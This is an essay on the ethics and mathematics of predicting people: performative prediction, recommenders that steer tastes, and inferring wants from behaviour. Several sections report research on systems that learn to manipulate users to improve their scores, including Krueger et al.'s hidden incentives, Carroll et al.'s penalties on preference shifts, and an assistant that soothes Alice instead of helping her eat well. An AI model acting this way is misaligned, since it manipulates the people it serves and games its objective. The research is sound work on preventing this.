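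Some philosophers reject Hume's account of freedom and think that a free person must be able to do either of two things in exactly the same circumstances. On their view, the threat to freedom is that earlier causes settle what we do, and refusing to make forecasts wouldn't remove that threat. A model that gives someone a 90 per cent chance of renewing a subscription leaves them just as able to cancel it.

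In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gives a better defence of the claim that models leave something out. She argues that a person's identity is never finished, since we form it partly in response to how others see us. Engineers could model the same person in many ways, using different data and measures of success, and none would be final. A feed might correctly classify a teenager as a football fan just as she starts to wonder whether she watches only for her father's sake.

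Every profile almost certainly leaves out something of this sort, but leaving something out is different from denying that it exists. A bus company can forecast Monday's passengers without considering why they are travelling, and without assuming that they have no reason to. Hildebrandt herself calls for "agonistic" machine learning, in which the people a system affects can contest how it models them. On her account, the danger is that someone will mistake one version of a person for the whole person and act on it.

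### Who decides what to do with the forecast?

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for a patient who can't speak for herself, for example after a severe stroke. Some ethicists have proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use correlations between people's social and demographic characteristics and their known wishes about healthcare to estimate what she would want. In King's terms, this is about as presumptuous as a forecast can be. It might estimate that 78 per cent of people like her would refuse a ventilator, but give no information about why she would.

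Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that much of the disagreement about this proposal comes from confusing prediction with decision. Three prominent objections to the predictor count only against letting it make the choice alone, and they support using it as evidence for the people who decide. Suppose the patient's daughter remembers that her mother watched a brother spend months on a ventilator and said she would never accept one. The doctors can consider this reason, which the forecast leaves out, alongside the 78 per cent. The figure could also help if the daughter were inclined to choose what she would want for herself.

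So the way people are treated can still take account of what a model omits. The critics' best response is that in practice it often doesn't. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) describes a "prediction gap" between what a model provides and what an organisation does with it. A model might give the probability that a customer is pregnant. A shop that sends her advertisements for cots has bet that she is and treated her accordingly. Véliz accepts forecasts about whole populations, for instance in public health, but objects to using them to give or refuse individuals opportunities. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation, she says that predicting a particular person's future in this way amounts to "creating a verdict".

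Carissa Véliz sees prediction as an exercise of power. According to its publisher, her book *Prophecy* (Penguin Random House, 2026) contends that prediction mainly promises domination over others, not knowledge of the future. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one, as when an official pronounces a couple married. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she argues that many predictions are "veiled commands". On her account, even someone who says "it's going to rain tomorrow" is telling the listener to take an umbrella, and a technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI is trying to sell it.

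This argument is persuasive about executives but applies less well to feeds. A command has to reach the person it is meant for, and viewers never learn that a model gave them an 8 per cent chance of clicking on a guitar lesson. The company has power over them because it controls what appears on their screens, and it uses the forecast to decide what to show. Véliz's theory therefore does little to show that a model can't represent people's reasons. It is more useful for explaining why people who have a forecast tend to act on it, regardless of what it leaves out.

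Véliz also has good examples of how hard it can be to argue with a prediction. When the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. Students couldn't argue that an examiner had misread their essays, because there were no essays. Véliz concludes that people have no way to argue against a decision based on a prediction. This is too strong, because they can dispute the data or show that the model doesn't suit the case. But the government changed the grades only after students protested publicly, which suggests that individual students' reasons hadn't counted for much.

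Makins's distinction protects people only if someone reviews the forecast before a decision is made, and has other information, time to consider it and the authority to depart from the model. Hospitals usually have such people, but a feed that ranks videos by predicted clicks has none, since it sorts them as soon as the model has scored them. Unless viewers have controls that work, anything the model leaves out will have no effect on how the feed treats them. The critics are close to right about feeds of this kind, but the reason is how companies have built them.

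### Is it wrong to judge people by others like them?

King's objection to presumptuous guesses also bears on the last premise, that treating someone without regard to their reasons dehumanises them. King imagines a student, Celina, who has applied for a part-time job at her university and is away when the offer arrives. In one version, her parents choose her a job selling university merchandise because they know she enjoys new experiences and is uncomfortable being assertive. In another, an administrator gives her the same job because he thinks that most women lack assertiveness and that a cheerful, attractive one will enjoy the attention.

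Celina gets the same job either way, but only the administrator seems to have done something objectionable. King then changes the example so that Celina has become more assertive on her travels and would now prefer to monitor the car parks. Both guesses are now wrong, yet her parents' mistake is still easier to excuse. King concludes that accuracy isn't all that matters. Dealing with a woman only as a member of a group means dealing with her "more like an object among other objects", which King links to Strawson's objective attitude.

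The example is persuasive partly because the administrator was sexist and could have written to her. An online bookshop may have only other people's purchases to go on when a customer is new. King concedes that we sometimes have to start this way, and does not object to medical research that generalises from some patients to others. The objection also does not apply to recommenders that use only a person's own history, though many systems use other people's as well.

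Judging people by others like them seems worse once they have offered better information about themselves, especially when the decision matters to them. The last premise therefore holds only in some cases. A transport planner can ignore why each driver is on the road without dehumanising any of them. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a score, and won't read her explanation of the gap in her career, is much harder to defend.

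### A friend, a card sharp and a bookshop

A friend who gets to the café first might order your usual flat white. Your friend can guess what you want after years of knowing you, but will get you something else if you say you have given up caffeine. Nobody would feel less respected because their friend usually guessed right. King counts this kind of understanding among the rewards of close relationships.

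A card sharp who has noticed that you rub your ear when you bluff may know you just as well in one respect. The card sharp also credits you with beliefs and intentions, such as thinking your hand is weak and wanting everyone else to fold, and uses this intentional stance to take your money. That may be fair between experienced players, who all know the others are watching them. But if you thought you had joined a friendly game, the scheme fails Kant's test because it works only while you don't know about it.

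The card sharp example shows why it wouldn't be enough to replace a crude click model with an assistant that understands its users' reasons. An assistant that better understood why a customer wanted to cancel a subscription would be better at helping her leave, but also at finding the argument most likely to stop her.

King's opening example is a bookshop that recommends whatever people of your age, gender, location and occupational status choose most often. Such a shop knows far less about you and has no idea why you read, so it is much closer to the critics' picture of prediction. Yet most people would rather deal with the shop than with the card sharp, because they can easily ignore a bad recommendation. That would change if the shop also used their postcode to set the price, or kept sending them thrillers after they said they only read poetry.

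King also notices that people readily accept a specific suggestion that fits a vaguer wish. Someone who just wants to be outdoors on a sunny morning may agree at once to go water skiing, and it will then seem that they wanted to water ski all along. This problem could affect even the friend, since someone who orders for you every week may be part of the reason you still drink flat whites.

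## When does a system built to predict people begin to change them?

A forecast can affect what it predicts. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics alone could never predict the economy, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in their survey *Performative Prediction* and call a prediction's influence on what it predicts "performativity".

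This influence can make a prediction come true or prove it wrong. If a video service predicts that someone will like a video and so puts it at the top of the screen, that person becomes more likely to watch it. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up.

Morgenstern was too pessimistic about public forecasts. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can be right, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the outcome. Suppose that forecasting no votes for a candidate would win her 20 per cent of the vote, and that forecasting every vote would win her 70 per cent. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must match the result it produces. There may be several such forecasts, and any of them would come true if published.

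### Learning and steering

Machine learning traditionally assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. It introduces a function called the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the pattern of behaviour people would show if a model with internal numbers θ were in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those people after they have responded to it.

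Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this risk into two parts. If φ is the model in use until now and θ is its replacement, then:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation shows that a prediction score can improve in two ways. The first term on the right is the new model's loss on people as they were under the old model. A developer who reduces it has learned more about them. The part in brackets is the change in loss that comes from the change in the people, and a developer who reduces it is steering them. The equation is true by definition, since the same quantity is both added and subtracted.

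Suppose a user clicks on cooking videos 60 per cent of the time, and the loss is the squared error, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. A forecast of 0.6 is out by 0.4 when the user clicks and by 0.6 when they don't, so its average loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. No other forecast can have a lower average loss for this user if the forecast doesn't change their behaviour.

Suppose another model forecasts 0.9, and the feed responds by showing so much cooking that the user starts clicking 90 per cent of the time. The loss is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the user had still clicked 60 per cent of the time, as before, the same forecast would have had a loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

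| Forecast | Loss on the old user | Change from steering | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.09 |

The second model had less information about the user but scored better. Comparing its forecasts with the user's later behaviour would not reveal the problem, because the user does click 90 per cent of the time.

When a forecast p matches the true probability, its squared error averages p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A system can therefore reduce its error by making people more consistent, whether they end up almost always clicking or almost never. A feed that put a user off cooking posts until they clicked on only 10 per cent of them would score 0.09, the same as one that raised their click rate to 90 per cent. A company that wants clicks would much prefer the higher rate, so optimising for accurate prediction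 and optimising for engagement can push the same user in opposite directions. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, observe that squared error does not measure how good the outcome is. They contrast it with a loss that counts failures to get the desired outcome and does not depend on the forecast.

### The forecast that comes true and the one that scores best

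Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performative stability from performative optimality. A model is performatively stable if, once people have responded to it, no other model would predict them better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once people had responded to that other model instead. In the cooking example, both forecasts are stable, but the second has the lower loss.

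In a gentler example, adapted from one of theirs, retraining leads to an accurate forecast, but an inaccurate one has a lower loss. Suppose a user clicks with probability 0.5 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the click rate by two. The company starts with a forecast of 0.6 and sees a click rate of 62 per cent. It retrains the model to forecast 0.62, sees 62.4 per cent, and after more retraining soon settles at 0.625, where the forecast matches the click rate. But the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.667, when the user clicks only 63.3 per cent of the time. This forecast is more than three points too high, yet its loss is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the accurate forecast. The higher forecast makes the user's behaviour more regular, which reduces the loss by slightly more than the inaccuracy adds to it.

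People who pay experts for forecasts face the same problem. They often use a proper scoring rule, under which experts expect to score best by reporting what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, and quotes a 1956 statement of that assumption. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when forecasts can affect events, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

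Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, offer a partial remedy. For yes-or-no questions on which the expert has limited influence, they design scoring rules that make the expert's best report as close as one likes to a forecast that comes true. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so the rules could apply to predicting whether someone clicks, but not which of fifty videos they choose. Even a perfect remedy of this kind would only guarantee that forecasts came true, as the forecast of 0.9 did for the user who now watches cooking all evening.

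Most companies deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a single stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and people respond weakly enough, but that model is not generally the optimal one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can check that a model is stable using only data collected while that model is in use, but checking that it is optimal also requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative. Retraining a feed every week on last week's clicks is therefore not a way of searching for the forecasts that steer people best.

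A system built to predict people may still change them by accident. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a mathematical model in which a recommender assumes people's tastes are fixed, but their tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The recommender can polarise its users if it mostly repeats what has worked and seldom tries anything else. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which concerns a field experiment, explains how a short campaign promoting one kind of video could affect a platform's feed even after the campaign ends, because people's responses can enter the data used for the next round of training.

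### Does the learner take the opportunity?

A system that could improve its score by changing people may not learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having an incentive from learning to act on it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn to cause the change given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves in the way the incentive favours.

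A news site could improve its predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive exists, but the system isn't exposed to it if training only compares each forecast with the click that follows and ignores who comes back the next day.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether training reveals such incentives. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A model fails if it makes this bad forecast to make its later task easier. In the second, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point immediately and raises it by a whole point in the next round. The researchers trained the program to count only its immediate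 reward, so it fails if it learns to cooperate.

Ordinary gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current loss, almost always passed the test. Population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, often failed. A copy that has made its own task easier does well in these comparisons, even though no single adjustment rewarded it for planning ahead. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made failure more common. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, failed three of five runs of the game even without a population, and in those runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

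The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step, so that any change it makes benefits another copy. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, apart from some cases with small populations. It did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and bored readers leave. Population-based training made that recommender's predictions more accurate and sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

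These were toy systems from 2020, and the researchers designed the simulation so that articles would always change readers. The lasting finding is that changing the training method can lead a system to steer readers even when the loss stays the same. The same may be true of whole companies, because the trials they run before launching a feature select among systems over a longer period than any single adjustment, much as population-based training does. These trials could favour a version that makes people easier to please even if no engineer intended it, though Krueger and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened on a real platform.

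### Penalising changes in taste

Some platforms now train recommenders to maximise long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions lead to better results later. This training can reward a recommender for changing its users, an incentive that a focus on short-term engagement would hide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is known for claiming that recommenders can gain by making their users more predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) tests this idea in simulation and tries to prevent the effect.

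Their method starts with records of what a feed has shown people and what they chose. A model learns from these to infer people's tastes and how those tastes change, and the researchers use it to simulate how tastes would change under a new recommender before its release. They compare the result with what they call safe shifts, which are changes in taste that they have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change. Another is how tastes would change if the feed showed people items at random, which the researchers use as a stand-in for having no recommender.

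Researchers have measured how far a recommender moves someone's tastes from a safe path by asking how much that person would have valued the same recommendations if their tastes had followed that path. Suppose a feed turns a gardener into a fan of wrestling and then shows her wrestling every night. She values it highly with her new tastes, but would have hated it with her old ones. The researchers added these alternative valuations to the training objective, so that a recommender could no longer do well merely by changing people's tastes to match what it showed them.

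The simulated users started with similar tastes. Their choices were less random in some regions of taste, and a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there. The table gives the average total value of the recommendations, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
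| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst when judged by the others. The short-term one also shifted people's tastes, but less. With the penalty, people stayed much closer to both safe paths. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, because engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised long-term system.

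The researchers trained the penalised system on the same three measures they used to judge it, so it was bound to look good to some extent. They also chose a setting in which manipulating users would improve a recommender's results. The simulation therefore supports Russell's claim that a recommender can do better by making people predictable, but it doesn't show how often real ones do this. More encouragingly, the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on users simulated from past records, as a company would probably have to.

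### Influence that people want

Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of a collision. If the alarm puts the chance of a crash at 90 per cent and the driver brakes in time, the forecast has a squared error of 0.81. If the system had made the same forecast silently, and drivers had crashed nine times out of ten, its average squared error would have been 0.09. Judging the system by forecast accuracy would therefore favour the silent version, which lets people crash.

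Predictions in hospitals can prevent or cause the outcomes they predict, as Fybish and Susnjak (2026) show in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff might arrange extra care that keeps her at home. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors might withdraw treatment that could have saved him. The first prediction would look wrong in the records, and the second would look right.

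Kim and Perdomo discuss American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. They suggest predicting the outcome under each possible decision instead of making a single forecast. A school might learn that a pupil has a 50 per cent chance of graduating without a tutor and a 75 per cent chance with one. It can then choose its goal, and the forecasts remain useful if that goal changes. A feed could predict its effects on viewers in the same way, but the method needs data from decisions made at random, so someone has to run the experiment. It also covers only effects on the outcome, not changes in the pupils' characteristics or in who attends the school.

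Helping people can make it harder to learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a job centre in Bavaria that sends people to training courses if a model predicts they will be unemployed for a long time. The courses change those people's prospects, so data about them becomes a less reliable guide to job seekers elsewhere in Germany. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and illustrates them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. These limits become looser as the centre sends more people on courses. A platform that steers the people in its trials could similarly draw wrong conclusions about everyone else.

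Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute over how to treat a model's influence on the people it predicts. One view accepts this influence as a possible good, while the other tries to cancel it out by anticipating how people will respond. They report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's argument that neither view is satisfactory, because the first may let people's values distort a model until nobody trusts it, and the second may lose the benefits of that influence.

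Preventing only the bad influence requires some idea of how people would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues admit that keeping people's tastes as they were is a crude standard, because people change their minds all the time. Their random feed seems better, but it still depends on what people happened to upload. If half the videos on a service are about football, half the random feed will be too, and the "natural" tastes it produces will partly reflect that. Someone who took up Portuguese because of a good recommendation would also count as having drifted from their natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

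*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for influence as one of several preferences people might have about how their preferences change. At each step, a designer would compare a person's tastes under the system with their tastes under some baseline, with one limit on the change in a single step and another on the total. This would allow gradual change and stop sudden conversions. But the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life, according to the proposal, and different baselines can give quite different answers. For example, a teenager's new passion for politics might be a large change compared with her tastes last year, a small one compared with how her friends changed without the app, and no change compared with what a chronological feed would have produced.

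Krueger and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which partly avoids this problem. They would remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it an incentive to preserve them. The system could still show someone an argument that changes their mind, provided that the change itself was not rewarded. If it were instead rewarded for preserving preferences, it would have an incentive to hide the argument.

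### Does business push companies to shape people?

Training can favour steering users even when nobody intends it. Shoshana Zuboff, the critic of "surveillance capitalism", thinks that business also creates this pressure. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) describes her "prediction imperative" as the idea that technology companies must keep getting better at predicting what their users need to secure their revenue. In this account, companies start by improving their algorithms, but as competition grows, the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it.

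Rystrøm tested this on Amazon's book recommendations, using about 51 million ratings that some 15 million people gave between 1998 and 2018. If Zuboff is right, it should have become harder over that period for readers to change their tastes. Rystrøm measured this difficulty with Barrier-to-Exit. Suppose a reader gradually loses interest in thrillers. The measure starts when her ratings show an unusually strong preference for thrillers by her own recent standards, ends when they show an unusually weak one, and adds up the preferences she reveals in between. A higher total suggests that she had to do more to show that her tastes had changed.

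After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, which compounds to roughly 43 per cent over twenty years. The trend was far too strong to be due to chance, but Rystrøm says the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation, and there are good reasons to agree. Amazon relies heavily on what people browse and buy, while the study used only their public ratings. The measure also covers only people who rated many books and then changed their tastes, about 50,000 readers or one in 300, so the results leave out anyone who found it so hard to change that they never did.

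The study also had no comparison group of readers who shopped without recommendations. Amazon, its range of books and the number of people reviewing them all grew enormously in those years, and any of these changes might have affected the trend. Even a proven effect would not establish the company's motive. A bookshop that persuades people to buy one thriller after another makes them more predictable, whether it wanted predictable customers or just wanted to sell thrillers. The study is therefore consistent with Zuboff's theory but supports it only weakly.

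### How much power do platforms have?

A company can gain from steering people only if its choices affect what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by making one of a specified set of changes to its algorithm. A platform with no performative power has to take people's behaviour as given, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat, so it can improve its predictions only by learning more about that behaviour.

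This work complicates Zuboff's account of competition. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase it. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users lose nothing by switching. Competition might therefore make companies more eager to shape their users but less able to. Real social networks are far from interchangeable, since people's friends and followers don't move with them.

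The best measurements concern search. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21 per cent on the second-slot average of about 0.023. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that secretly rearranged search results at random for people who had installed it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the study, which analysed tens of thousands of clicks, found that consistently moving the top result down could distort as much as 66 per cent of its traffic.

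The researchers applied the effect of rank found in the experiment to a hypothetical price-comparison site that gets 80 per cent of its search visitors from Google, 70 per cent of them while it is among the top two results. Allowing for a weaker effect in second place, they estimated that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

People may click on whatever comes first without any change in what they want. Two experiments with social feeds come closer to measuring such a change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to change how prominently hostile political posts appeared on X, which changed how people felt about their political opponents. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook,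 X and Reddit, and report that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the results may apply more to people willing to live with an altered feed than to everyone else.

These experiments show that the order of posts can change people's attitudes as well as their clicks. They don't show that any platform has improved its predictions by making its users more predictable. A platform could test this with the equation above by randomly assigning some users to a new feed and leaving the rest on the old one. After a few months, it would show both groups the same sample of videos and compare how well the new model predicted their clicks. If the model's loss was 0.20 on users of the new feed and 0.23 on the others, the difference of 0.03 would be the part of its score that came from changing people. Large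 platforms already run randomised trials, so they would only need to run some of them for longer and add this measurement.

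## Can a system aim at what people want rather than what they do?

A recommender that never steered anyone would still have to rank videos by some standard. It could rank them by what people want instead of what they are likely to click, but unlike clicks, wants leave no record. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that designers often "predict one thing, while hoping for another". The paper calls a task an inversion problem when its real goal is a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, that designers must infer from behaviour because the data don't record it.

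They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but they need the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Interpreting clicks also requires a theory, which is easy to forget because clicks seem easier to interpret than echoes.

### The smart pantry

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. It never runs out of milk, and it sometimes finds a new food the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to cope by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner eats whatever Doritos are there, the pantry switches to large bags and keeps ordering more. In the example, the manufacturer wants only to make a pantry that people will enjoy for years and recommend to friends. The supply grows without anyone trying to exploit the owner, because the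 manufacturer assumed that people want whatever they eat.

Recommenders can make the same mistake with clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit which found that Facebook's News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. Yet the users said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends from their own group. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. The News Feed model had probably learned from automatic reactions that users would not defend if asked.

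Their third example is a program that reads X-rays. Its developers usually train it to predict what a radiologist would say, but a hospital wants to know what the radiologist would conclude when alert and careful. Some research suggests that radiologists' errors are up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that perfectly predicted a tired radiologist's diagnoses would repeat all the mistakes in them.

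### Why better predictions don't close the gap

Suppose two customers each eat a bag of crisps on 80 per cent of the evenings when there is one in the cupboard. One is happy with the habit, and the other is trying to quit and regrets every bag. If a bag is worth 1 to the happy snacker and −1 to the quitter, stocking crisps for both gives them 0.8 and −0.8 per evening, an average of zero per customer. Stocking them only for the happy snacker raises the average to 0.4. Better prediction can't identify which customer to stock crisps for, because the best forecast is 80 per cent for both, and ten more years of records wouldn't change it.

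Other behaviour might help to tell them apart. The quitter may buy smaller bags, for instance. But someone has to decide that small bags are a sign of restraint, when they could also mean that the customer dislikes crisps going stale.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It explains a person's behaviour by combining a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each thing, with a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and lapses. An observer who can already predict the behaviour π perfectly then looks for a pair that would produce it, so that p(R) = π. The paper proves that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants.

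The quitter's evenings therefore fit the theories that she wants crisps and gets them, that she wants to avoid them and fails, and that she wants nothing and acts from habit. Preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. If one takes any sensible account of a person and reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it, the reversals cancel out. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove it, that a realistic account of human weaknesses is more complicated than the theory that people always want exactly what they do.

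People still manage to recognise one another's mistakes. When a chess player blunders away her queen, nobody thinks she wanted to lose it. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, we do this with shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, even if it includes what people say, because telling someone "I'm trying to quit" is also behaviour. It is reasonable to trust this statement more than the empty bags, but doing so also relies on a normative assumption.

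Kleinberg and colleagues propose a remedy that relies openly on such assumptions. Designers would compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end, and be suspicious of content where these behaviours diverge. They would also ask a small sample of people what they really want, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and apply the result to similar people. A survey might show, for instance, that most pantry owners aged 50 wish they ate fewer Doritos, while teenage athletes mind much less. This would help many customers, but designers would be inferring what one 50-year-old wants from what others of that age say.

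Even the least automatic behaviour recorded may be partly automatic, so designers would need a mathematical model of the mind to estimate what people would do on full reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that suitable methods don't exist yet but argue that imperfect ones would still help. Search engines, for example, improved once their designers allowed for people's habit of clicking on whatever comes first. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that balancing several goals won't solve the problem if the data reflect none of the goals that matter. In a feed that balances clicks against shares, for example, both may be reflexes.

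### Machines that are unsure what people want

The main proposals for serving people's wants make different assumptions about how people reveal those wants, but some cases are hard for every proposal. The quitter has an impulse that conflicts with her plan. Someone else might come to love jazz because his music app kept playing it. Or the system might itself produce the approval that its makers use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

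One proposal is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal, but at first only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these based on what the person does. It then chooses the action with the best average result.

This uncertainty can make asking worthwhile. Suppose a new customer has a 50 per cent chance of being a contented snacker, and the annoyance of being asked subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. Ordering a bag without asking is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and so is ordering nothing. Asking is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because the pantry then orders crisps only for a snacker. If the chance were 95 per cent, ordering without asking would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and asking only 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the pantry should not ask.

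The assistance games that researchers had solved mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10^400. A player builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct block scores a point and each incorrect one loses a point. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra height.

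The assistant predicts the player's next moves to work out how to help with the house. When the player removed a block, the assistant inferred what was wrong with the wall, so the correction affected more than that block. This seems close to responding to a person's reasons, and it relies partly on prediction.

The method depends on a model of how people act on their goals (Armstrong and Mindermann's planner). In Minecraft, assuming that players are trying to build the house they want is fairly safe. A pantry that made the same assumption about the quitter would raise its estimate that she wanted crisps with each bag, and would soon stop asking. The standard game also fixes the person's goal at the start, so a music app that used it would infer that the man had always liked jazz. The game protects Alice from flattery that only improves her ratings, because the assistant's score depends on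 her real goal. But if that goal can change, the designer must decide whether to judge the assistant by her old goal or her new one.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A simpler approach is to ask people what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter that did this with 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the feed Twitter had ranked for each user by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

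Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers varied in the chronological feed), but preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18. Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and political tweets there were angrier by 0.75. The engagement feed's tweets also expressed more hostility to political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

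Predicted engagement matched what people said they wanted slightly better overall than time of posting did, but it failed, as one might expect, on posts that provoke people. These differences are averages, and the audit looked at each feed at only one moment. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and filled the feed with each person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from people's political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile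 tweet rather than at random, hostility fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side.

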